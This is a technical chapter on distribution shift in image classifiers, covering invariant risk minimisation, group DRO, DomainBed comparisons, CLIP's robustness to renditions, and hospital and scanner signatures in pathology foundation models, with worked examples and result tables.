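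With fewer conditions, IRM can rely on a combination of features that only looks invariant. Suppose that at hospital A, tumour slides contain 2 units more haematoxylin than healthy ones and 1 unit more eosin, for reasons to do with the laboratory. At hospital B, the differences are 1 and 2. Each dye is more informative at one hospital than at the other, so IRM would reject either dye alone. But the total amount of dye differs by 3 units at both hospitals. If its random variation is also the same at both, the total looks as invariant as the tissue itself, and a classifier that uses both the total and the tissue has a lower loss than one that uses only the tissue. A third hospital with differences of 2 and −1 would show that the total is not invariant, because the total there differs by only 1 unit.

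Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear data is more discouraging. They constructed a classifier that behaves like the invariant classifier on nearly all the training data and like the ERM classifier almost everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can differ from the invariant classifier on fewer than four in a million training examples, so the difference barely affects the penalty. If the environmental features are reversed strongly enough in the target, this classifier gets about 97% of the inputs wrong. The same argument applies to several successors of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between the training conditions.

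The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists. Training may not find it, and the network trained on coloured digits did not behave like such a classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that their own linear theorem requires a number of conditions that grows with the number of parameters, although two were often enough in their experiments. They had no proof for the non-linear case. A developer therefore has no guarantee for a deep network, and three or four hospitals provide few conditions compared with the number of ways slides can vary.

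### Group distributionally robust optimisation

If the developer knows which surface condition is misleading and has recorded it for every training image, there is a more direct approach. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_f\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Each group $g$ is usually a combination of a class and a surface condition, as in worst-group accuracy. During training, the program gives more weight to groups with a higher loss.

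The coloured digits have four groups, one for each pairing of recorded label and colour. The colour rule is 100% accurate in the two groups where colour matches the label and 0% accurate in the two where it does not. The shape rule is 75% accurate in all four, because the colour swaps did not depend on the label flips. The colour rule has the higher average accuracy, at 85% against 75%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 75% for the shape rule.

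The choice of groups strongly affects the result. If the groups are the two training sets, the colour rule's worst accuracy is 80%, which beats the shape rule's 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, minimising the worst loss over training conditions amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses. Every weighted average of 80% and 90% is above 75%, so the colour rule has the higher average accuracy whatever the weights.

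#### Why large networks need regularisation

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on three datasets. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show water birds on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces belong to blond men. In MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions.

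| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, trained to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data. With ordinary settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to improve. The networks made mistakes on the rare groups only when tested on new examples.

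Stopping early prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so it makes some errors. With ERM, these errors are concentrated in the rare groups. Group DRO spreads them more evenly, but lowers average accuracy by about 1 to 3 points. A much stronger penalty on large weights had an effect similar to early stopping on the two image datasets, but did not help on MultiNLI.

Models also generalise less well on small groups. In one Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. The added term is ten times larger for a group of 56 images than for a group of 5,600.

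### Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

Rebalancing the training data is simpler. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the wrong label for 15% of the training images. A developer can give each of these images about 5.7 times the weight of the others, or discard 82% of the others. Either way, colour then predicts the right label half of the time, and shape does so three-quarters of the time. Discarding leaves only 15,000 of the 50,000 images. Weighting has the same weakness as group DRO, because it has little effect once a network fits every training image.

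Last-layer retraining applies the balanced data to only a small part of the network:

1. Train the whole network by ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Assemble a set with the same number of images from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set.

This takes little computing time and few images. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so a balanced set could use 56 from each of the four groups, or 224 in total. However, it cannot restore shape information that the deeper layers have lost.

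#### Working without group labels

IRM requires a record of which training condition each image came from, and the other methods all require the developer to know the surface condition of at least some images. Just Train Twice does not need group labels in training. It trains one network, treats the images that network misclassifies as members of rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second network.

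On the coloured digits, this method works if the first network relies on colour, because its mistakes are then the images where colour misleads. If the first network relied on shape, its mistakes would be the images with flipped labels, and giving those more weight would train the second network to predict the wrong labels. The method therefore depends on the first network making the mistakes the developer wants to correct.

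Delzer and Bender compared several corrections on scarce data with a very strong misleading correlation. They tested each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels obtained from SpRAy's heatmaps. Methods based on explaining the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in the comparison and the only one that did not need group labels. It makes a minimally changed copy of an image that reverses the classifier's answer, which can reveal the feature behind the answer. It then adds such copies to the training data to break the misleading correlation. The results call for some caution because Bender helped to develop this method, and because the study used group DRO only to repair networks that were already biased, although developers normally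 use it from the start.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, most of them tested with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight of these methods using the same setup for each. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into several conditions. One dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another has wildlife photographs from different cameras.

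They held out each condition in turn as the target and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for every method and target, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average target accuracy over the seven datasets for some of the methods, with settings chosen using either held-out images from the training conditions or images from the target.

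| Method | Chosen on training conditions | Chosen on target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way they chose the settings. CORAL and DANN, which align features, could align only the source conditions here. ERM also beat the best published average on the four datasets where they made that comparison. On the dataset with paintings and cartoons, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with the published best of 84.5%. They credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from the same improvements.

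The result is weaker evidence about IRM than it might seem, because in six of the seven datasets the conditions change how the images look but probably not the right label for a given image. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ERM to do well in such cases. Colored MNIST is the only dataset in which the relation between image and label changes across conditions. Group DRO also used whole conditions as its groups, and with those groups it cannot stop a classifier from relying on the colour rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves questioned whether the datasets were realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons.

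### Choosing a model without target data

Every method here has settings, such as IRM's $\lambda$, and a bad choice can undo the method completely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested three ways to choose them. The table gives accuracy on the coloured digits with reversed colours:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from both training sets | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
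| Each training set left out in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Images from the target | 30.0% | 65.2% | 37.4% |

IRM came close to its published accuracy only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled images from the target, which a developer would not have. On images from the training sets, models that use the colour rule score higher, so the more IRM reduces a model's reliance on colour, the lower the model scores.

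Leaving out a training set does not solve the problem. With only two sets, each trial network trains on one of them, so IRM has no second set to compare it with. The colour rule is also still more accurate than the shape rule on the set left out.

Worst-group accuracy on the validation images would lead to the right choice if the developer has recorded the colours and the rare groups contain enough images to measure it reliably.

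Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no such rule can work for every target. If two versions of a network disagree about an input, the target could consist of only that input, with either version's answer as the correct label. The source data would be the same either way, so any rule based on them must sometimes choose the wrong version.

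Using source data to choose among saved versions of a network can still make its probabilities more reliable. Liu and colleagues did 540 training runs with five methods and saved 51 versions of the network in each run. Their rule is to keep the versions whose source accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best, then pick the one with the most reliable probabilities on source data.

They developed the rule on one dataset and tested it in the 360 runs on the other two. Compared with choosing by source accuracy alone, the rule lowered the average calibration error in the target from 2.77 to 2.48 on Office-Home and from 9.10 to 8.90 on wildlife photographs (on the paper's own scale). Average target accuracy rose by 0.2 points, but the confidence interval includes zero. Of all 540 runs, 14% lost at least one point of accuracy.

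Calibration alone is a poor criterion for choosing a model. Using it on Office-Home selected the untrained network in about 95% of runs, with a target accuracy of around 2%. An untrained network can be well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both close to zero.

### Comparisons since DomainBed

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, after training more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. Pretraining and augmentation brought large gains over ERM in many cases, though no method was best for every dataset and type of shift. This conflicts with DomainBed less than it seems to, because DomainBed's ERM baseline already included pretraining and augmentation on five of its seven datasets. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022) supports this reading.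 It tested seven pretrained models and five training methods on five datasets, and found that ERM with augmentation is very hard to beat if the pretrained model is suitable.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks across 95 combinations of source and target, using ERM and eight specialised methods. They chose all settings using data from the training conditions. The table shows average target accuracy for ERM, two of the specialised methods, and networks trained directly on the target.

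| Task | ERM | MBCD | MOOSA | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in other kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.9% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 69.1% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

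MBCD was the best method for the kitchens in this comparison and the worst for the motors. Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. That seems to slightly understate the gains from MOOSA, which beat ERM by between 1 and 8 points in all ten of their averages for training on several conditions. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles. JAT, which explicitly trains features to be the same in every condition, gained only one point on the motors. Every method still does much worse than networks trained on the target.

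*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) removes weights that different training conditions push in opposite directions. The two sets of coloured digits would push this way on a network that has settled on 85% confidence in colour, as in the IRM calculation. After losing 40% of their weights, the pruned networks were more accurate in new conditions than the full ones. DomainBed's history suggests waiting for independent tests before relying on this gain.

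### When the right rule depends on the condition

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that one rule is right everywhere. But the habitat can help identify a blurred animal, as in work on targeted augmentation, though a classifier that uses the habitat directly may come to rely on it as a shortcut.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, use the surface condition only to decide which source conditions to trust. Their method, LADDER, works as follows:

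1. Train one part of the network to represent the content of an image and another to represent its style.
2. Freeze both parts and train a separate classifier on the content for each source condition.
3. Summarise the style of each source condition and of a batch of unlabelled target images.
4. Find the source conditions closest to the target in style, and average their classifiers' scores with weights proportional to $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $d$ is the distance in style and $\tau$ is a setting.

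If three source hospitals are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a new hospital and $\tau$ is 1, their classifiers get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The network does not change after training, but the method needs unlabelled images from the target when it is in use, so it is close to domain adaptation. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on satellite images and wildlife photographs, overall and averaged over groups.

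LADDER assumes that conditions that look alike have similar rules. The coloured digits break this assumption. Red and green are about equally common in all three sets, so the weights would not show that the link between colour and label had reversed.

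## Pretraining on large and varied data

A supplier with slides from four hospitals can compare only four conditions. Pretraining can cover far more, because foundation models learn from millions of images or more. If the pretraining data include nearly every condition the classifier will meet, distribution shift might mostly stop being a problem.

### CLIP and unfamiliar styles

Much of the case for scale comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions on the web. Training brings its representation of each picture closer to that of the matching caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

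Networks trained on ImageNet photographs lose much of their accuracy on sketches, paintings and clip art of the same objects. If we plot each network's accuracy in one of these styles against its accuracy on photographs, the points tend to fall on a line like the ones Miller and colleagues described, so accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy in the other style. CLIP did much better on these pictures than the line would predict. Researchers call a model's height above the line its effective robustness.

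In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues showed that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the distribution of its training data, according to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The amount of data, the use of captions and the training loss made little difference. Networks trained on the same data by other methods were about equally robust.

That finding left two possible explanations. CLIP might have learned from varied photographs what a dog looks like so thoroughly that it could recognise one in a drawing, or its web data might have contained many drawings of dogs. Mayilvahanan and others had earlier removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were sketches, paintings or similar, so the network had still trained on those styles.

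#### Removing the styles

The 2024 study removed whole styles:

1. The researchers labelled 19,000 random pictures from LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million captioned pictures. A picture with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. Mixed cases were ambiguous.
2. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so strictly that about 98% of the pictures accepted as natural really were natural, and likewise for renditions.
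3. This gave them 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They discarded the other 64% of the collection as uncertain.
4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several of these also mixed the two styles.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pictures each, changing only the mixture.

| Training pictures (57 million) | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, renditions |
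|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on the random sample. The third row is the cleanest comparison, because the random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

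Adding more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets between 4 and 57 million pictures. On most rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs stayed at around 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample. They expect the same at larger scales, but they tested only up to 57 million pictures, so the result may not hold for billions.

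The model trained on photographs learned something that carried over to renditions, since 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But some of the 17.8% may come from renditions that slipped through the filter, since an error rate of 2% in 57 million pictures would leave about a million that were not purely natural.

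### New conditions and familiar ones

Whether CLIP generalised to clip art or trained on it does not matter to someone who only wants to sort clip art, but it matters to a developer who uses the score to predict accuracy in some further condition. The model trained on photographs alone shows how much accuracy can fall when a style is new to the model. A developer who saw only the results for the model trained on the random sample, which was slightly more accurate on renditions than on photographs, might conclude that a change of style does not reduce accuracy.

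This mistake is easy to make with web data because even a small share of a huge dataset can contain many images. The researchers estimate that renditions make up only about 8% to 14% of LAION-200M, but that is at least 16 million images. LAION-C reduces this problem by using unusual distortions.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology allows a more detailed test because researchers usually know which hospital supplied each slide. Most pathology foundation models learn from unlabelled slides by self-supervised training, which rewards a network for representing patterns that recur in its data. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out that stains and scanners also produce recurring patterns, so a model can learn these along with the biology.

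*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced a robustness index to measure whether biological or medical center features dominate in a model. A value above 1 means that biological features dominate. Only one of ten models exceeded 1, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, the cause was typically images of another class from the same hospital.

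Jonah Kömen, de Jong and others then developed PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. It uses a revised index. For each patch, the program finds the patches with the most similar representations, known as its nearest neighbours. Each neighbour belongs to one of four groups:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
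| **Same class** | uninformative | biology ($SO$) |
| **Other class** | hospital signature ($OS$) | uninformative |

A neighbour with the same class and the same hospital could be close for either reason, and one that shares neither is close for some other reason. The index therefore counts only the other two groups, over all patches:

$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{SO}{SO+OS}.$$

Suppose a tumour patch has 11 neighbours. Eight are tumours from the same hospital, two are tumours from other hospitals and one is healthy tissue from the same hospital. This patch adds 2 to $SO$ and 1 to $OS$, which alone would give an index of about 0.67. Biology dominates when the index is above 0.5, and a value of 1 means that no informative neighbour was close because of its hospital.

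*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where part of the team works, reports that the source hospital could be identified from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

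More training data helped but did not remove the problem. The rank correlation between the amount of training data and the index was 0.692, so data size accounts for about half of the variation in the models' ranking. Accuracy was still lower at some centres after stain normalisation was combined with batch correction, which adjusts the representations to reduce differences between hospitals.

A model's average can also hide a very poor result on one dataset. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of 0.47 for the model Phikon-v2, which is the average of 0.77 on images of oesophageal cancer, 0.62 on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and 0.02 on the Camelyon images of lymph nodes. The Camelyon score means that almost every informative neighbour came from the same hospital and had the wrong class.

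#### How much the index covers

Grisi and colleagues found that the index excludes most Camelyon image patches. A patch's 11 nearest neighbours often all share its tissue class and hospital, and such a patch doesn't affect the score. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches counted. The first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th most similar. Two models' scores can therefore be based on different sets of patches.

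Their alternative, CRoMa, searches outwards from each patch until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind. It then compares the average distance to each kind and produces a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive if patches of the same class from other hospitals are closer. Because every patch gets a score, a developer can look at the worst scores as well as the typical one.

On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of 20 pathology models, and the ranking was nearly the same as with the original index. But the hospital dominated for some patches in every model, from 9% of patches for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Even Virchow2 and CONCH, which had the highest medians, had shares of 13% and 23%.

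The comparison also included DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Its index on Camelyon was 0.56, higher than for 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the least accurate at separating tumour from normal tissue. One explanation is that training on slides makes a network sensitive to fine differences between laboratories as well as between tissues, so more data from the relevant field may strengthen a shortcut.

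Whether a condition appeared in the pretraining data matters here too. Midnight-12k came seventh on Camelyon but first on the images from TCGA, its only source of pretraining slides. Grisi and colleagues warn that this overlap may have helped it, though it cannot easily explain why the model also came first on the oesophageal images.

### One slide, five scanners

PathoROB compares hospitals, which differ in their patients, stains and scanners at once. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They took 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each from a different patient, and scanned every slide on five machines. Two of the scanners were the same model, which provided a control. The researchers tested 13 pathology models and a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

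One test measures whether a model can recognise a slide after a change of scanner. For each scan from one machine, the program finds the most similar scan from another and checks whether both show the same slide. The match rate between a Grundium and a Philips scanner was 81.8% for CONCHv1.5 but 25.8% for Phikon-v2. The rate between the two identical machines was nearly perfect for every model.

Choosing the network with the smallest average distance between scans of the same slide would have meant choosing the ResNet-50, whose match rate was among the lowest. The ResNet-50 placed all the slides close together, including those of different patients, so its small distances were not evidence of stability.

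#### Stable rankings and unstable probabilities

Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on breast cancer slides from TCGA to predict tumour grade and three standard biomarkers. On the Stockholm slides, the AUC was broadly similar across scanners, apart from some drops in the grading tasks. The predicted probabilities were less stable. For most pairs of different scanners, the classifiers tended to give the same slide a higher probability when it was scanned on one machine than on the other.

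This is a real-world version of the paler stain that halves every score, which keeps the ranking the same but moves some slides' scores across a fixed threshold. A slide's true diagnosis is the same whichever machine scans it, so if the classifier's average probability for the same slides differs between two machines, it cannot be well calibrated on both.

The researchers measured the effect on decisions with Fleiss' kappa, which is

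$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

If the scanners lead to the same decision 90% of the time and chance would produce 50% agreement, $\kappa$ is 0.8. Across the models and tasks, $\kappa$ ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, so the choice of scanner sometimes changed the decision even where the AUC showed no problem.

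#### Size and stability

Larger and newer models were not consistently more stable. UNI2-h did not consistently beat its predecessor UNI, and Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, was at least as sensitive as Virchow, trained on 1.5 million. This seems to contradict PathoROB, where models trained on more data tended to have a higher index and Virchow2 was among the best.

The two tests use different tasks, which may explain why their results conflict. PathoROB measures whether tumour and normal tissue, or different cancers, are further apart than hospitals are. The match rate measures whether a model can tell one breast cancer from another after a change of scanner, which is a much finer distinction. Virchow2 could separate the broad classes widely enough to pass the first test and still fail the second.

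Both studies found an advantage for models trained on images and text together. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most stable across scanners, though their AUCs were not among the highest. CONCH was trained on more than a million captioned images from medical publications, which must come from many laboratories. Thiringer and colleagues think this variety is the most likely reason for the stability, but they could not separate its effect from that of learning to match images with text.

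### Fine-tuning on matched slides

If a pretrained model's representations contain information about stain and scanner, further training can try to remove it. Paired scans, which are images of the same specimen from different scanners, are especially useful because the model should ignore the differences between them. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six types of scanner. They kept the foundation model frozen and added a small network after it, trained with a method they call ScanGen. This method makes representations of the same specimen from different scanners more similar, and those of different specimens from the same scanner less similar.

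At the same time, the classifier learned to predict a mutation in the gene EGFR. Disagreement between scanners, measured as the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, fell for all five foundation models tested. For H-Optimus-0, it fell from 0.324 to 0.215, while the AUC rose from 0.821 to 0.835. For Prov-GigaPath, disagreement fell only from 0.450 to 0.414. The added network also works only for the task it was trained for.

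SPECTRA changes the foundation model itself, so that developers can reuse the result for other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes the method, which uses the images of Ochi and colleagues. These show the same 16,278 places in a set of tissue samples under every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. Each training step works as follows:

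1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 places in the tissue. This gives 1,800 images.
2. For each image, compare its representation with the 900 images from the other combination. One of these shows the same place.
3. Adjust the model so that the matching image becomes more similar and the other 899 less similar.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so neither can help the model find the match. It has to use the tissue. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and candidate $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1, then the loss for image $i$ is, leaving out a weighting by tissue type,

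$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/0.07}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/0.07}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right match. If the match has a similarity of 0.9 and each wrong candidate has 0.6, the probability is only 7%, because there are so many wrong candidates. If training lowers their similarity to 0.3, the probability rises to 85%.

The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small number of added weights, equal to less than 5% of the model's size. The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. They applied the method to seven models, three times each.

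| Model | Robustness index before | After | AUC on 38 slide tasks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

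The gains in the index are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide which saved version of each model to keep. The AUC played no part in that choice, so its rise is better evidence that the models became more useful. The models also became better at finding the same piece of tissue under scanners and stains left out of training. They found the right match among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time with new scanners and 88% to 93% of the time with new stains. The training data included tissue from the same places, so this tests new colours but not new tissue.

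#### What got worse

On a separate set of patch-classification tasks, the average calibration error rose for four of the seven models, and for Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h the rise was clearly larger than the variation between runs. A developer who adopts one of these versions for its better AUC would still need to check that its probabilities are well calibrated.

Accuracy also fell on a task that uses images from TCGA, dropping in 20 of 21 combinations of model and test, by an average of 5 points. Each TCGA source code corresponds to one hospital and one type of cancer, so a model can score well by recognising where a slide came from. The fine-tuning may have reduced that ability, which would lower the score without making the model worse at pathology. But it may also have removed useful biological detail. The images with different stains come from neighbouring slices that do not contain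 exactly the same cells, and the model is trained to ignore those real differences. The experiments cannot separate the two effects.

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models for the same purpose and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representations of Camelyon images grouped largely by scanner, and images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single group. Afterwards, the representations grouped by whether the tissue contained a tumour, even though the fine-tuning used no data from the Camelyon hospitals.

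Their results suggest that worse calibration is not inevitable. Calibration error fell for five models and rose for the other five. UNI2-h was among those that improved, whereas SPECTRA made its calibration worse. It is hard to say what made the difference, because the paper does not describe the training method or the data behind it. The original Phikon remained fragile even after fine-tuning, with an index of only 0.24 on Camelyon.

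### Coverage and structure

One reading of these results is that developers can solve the problem just by collecting examples of every condition. The CLIP experiment strongly supports this, since 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions. Small additions can help too. In the sarcoma study, Chai and colleagues found that foundation models were more robust to new stains and scanners when the classifier's training data included a few slides with varied stains.

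Variety counts more than volume. When Carloni and colleagues trained with two to six types of scanner, agreement improved with each addition up to five. Three types were enough for a 27% improvement across all six. But combinations with two scanners from the same Leica series were often among the worst, since the second added little new.

Sazdar and colleagues interpret the CLIP experiment differently, as evidence that generalisation needs structural constraints, such as their own pruning method, and not just more data. The experiment supports only part of this. More photographs did not solve the problem, but more renditions largely did, without any change to the network or its loss.

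Pathology provides the stronger argument for structure. Foundation models have trained on slides from many laboratories, yet the hospital can still be identified from their representations. Ordinary self-supervised training includes varied stains but does not indicate that the variation is irrelevant. SPECTRA added that information using images of a single set of tissue samples, a tiny amount compared with the millions of slides used to pretrain Virchow2, and every model's index rose. Stain augmentation supplies the same kind of information artificially, by giving two colourings of an image the same label.

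Structure still depended on coverage. SPECTRA needed real examples of stains and scanners, and ScanGen worked better with more kinds of scanner. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* calls better pretraining and explicit training for invariance complementary, which fits this evidence better than the view that either one is enough. Coverage may be enough where a developer can list and sample the conditions in advance, but no dataset can include scanners that have not been built yet.

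### How narrow training data bring shortcuts back

A classifier built on a robust foundation model may still not be robust, because it can use any hospital signature that predicts the diagnosis in the developer's own labelled data.

Suppose the two diagnoses are equally common and hospital A supplies 90% of the tumour patches and 10% of the healthy ones, while hospital B supplies the rest. Evidence from independent sources adds up in log-odds, defined as $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$. Knowing that a patch comes from hospital B then changes the log-odds of a tumour by $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$.

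If the tissue in a tumour patch from B would alone give an 80% probability of a tumour, the hospital's effect lowers the log-odds from 1.4 to −0.8, or a probability of 31%, and the classifier calls the patch healthy. A clearer tumour, with a probability of 95% from the tissue alone, falls to 68% and is still classified correctly. If hospital A had supplied 99% of the tumours and 1% of the healthy patches, even the clearer tumour would fall to 16%. If tumours and healthy tissue were in equal proportions at both hospitals, the hospital would not affect the prediction, however easily the classifier could recognise it.

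Fine-tuning the whole model on narrow data can also damage the representation itself. If the new training images are all photographs, a change that improves recognition of photographs but ruins recognition of sketches won't increase the training loss. Freezing the pretrained weights prevents this damage, but the final classifier can still rely on the hospital as a cue just as easily.

A representation dominated by biology gives some protection against shortcuts. Grisi and colleagues deliberately trained simple classifiers on data that contained a shortcut, and the classifiers built on models with a higher median margin lost less accuracy. In these models, the hospital signature must outweigh stronger evidence from the tissue to change a prediction.
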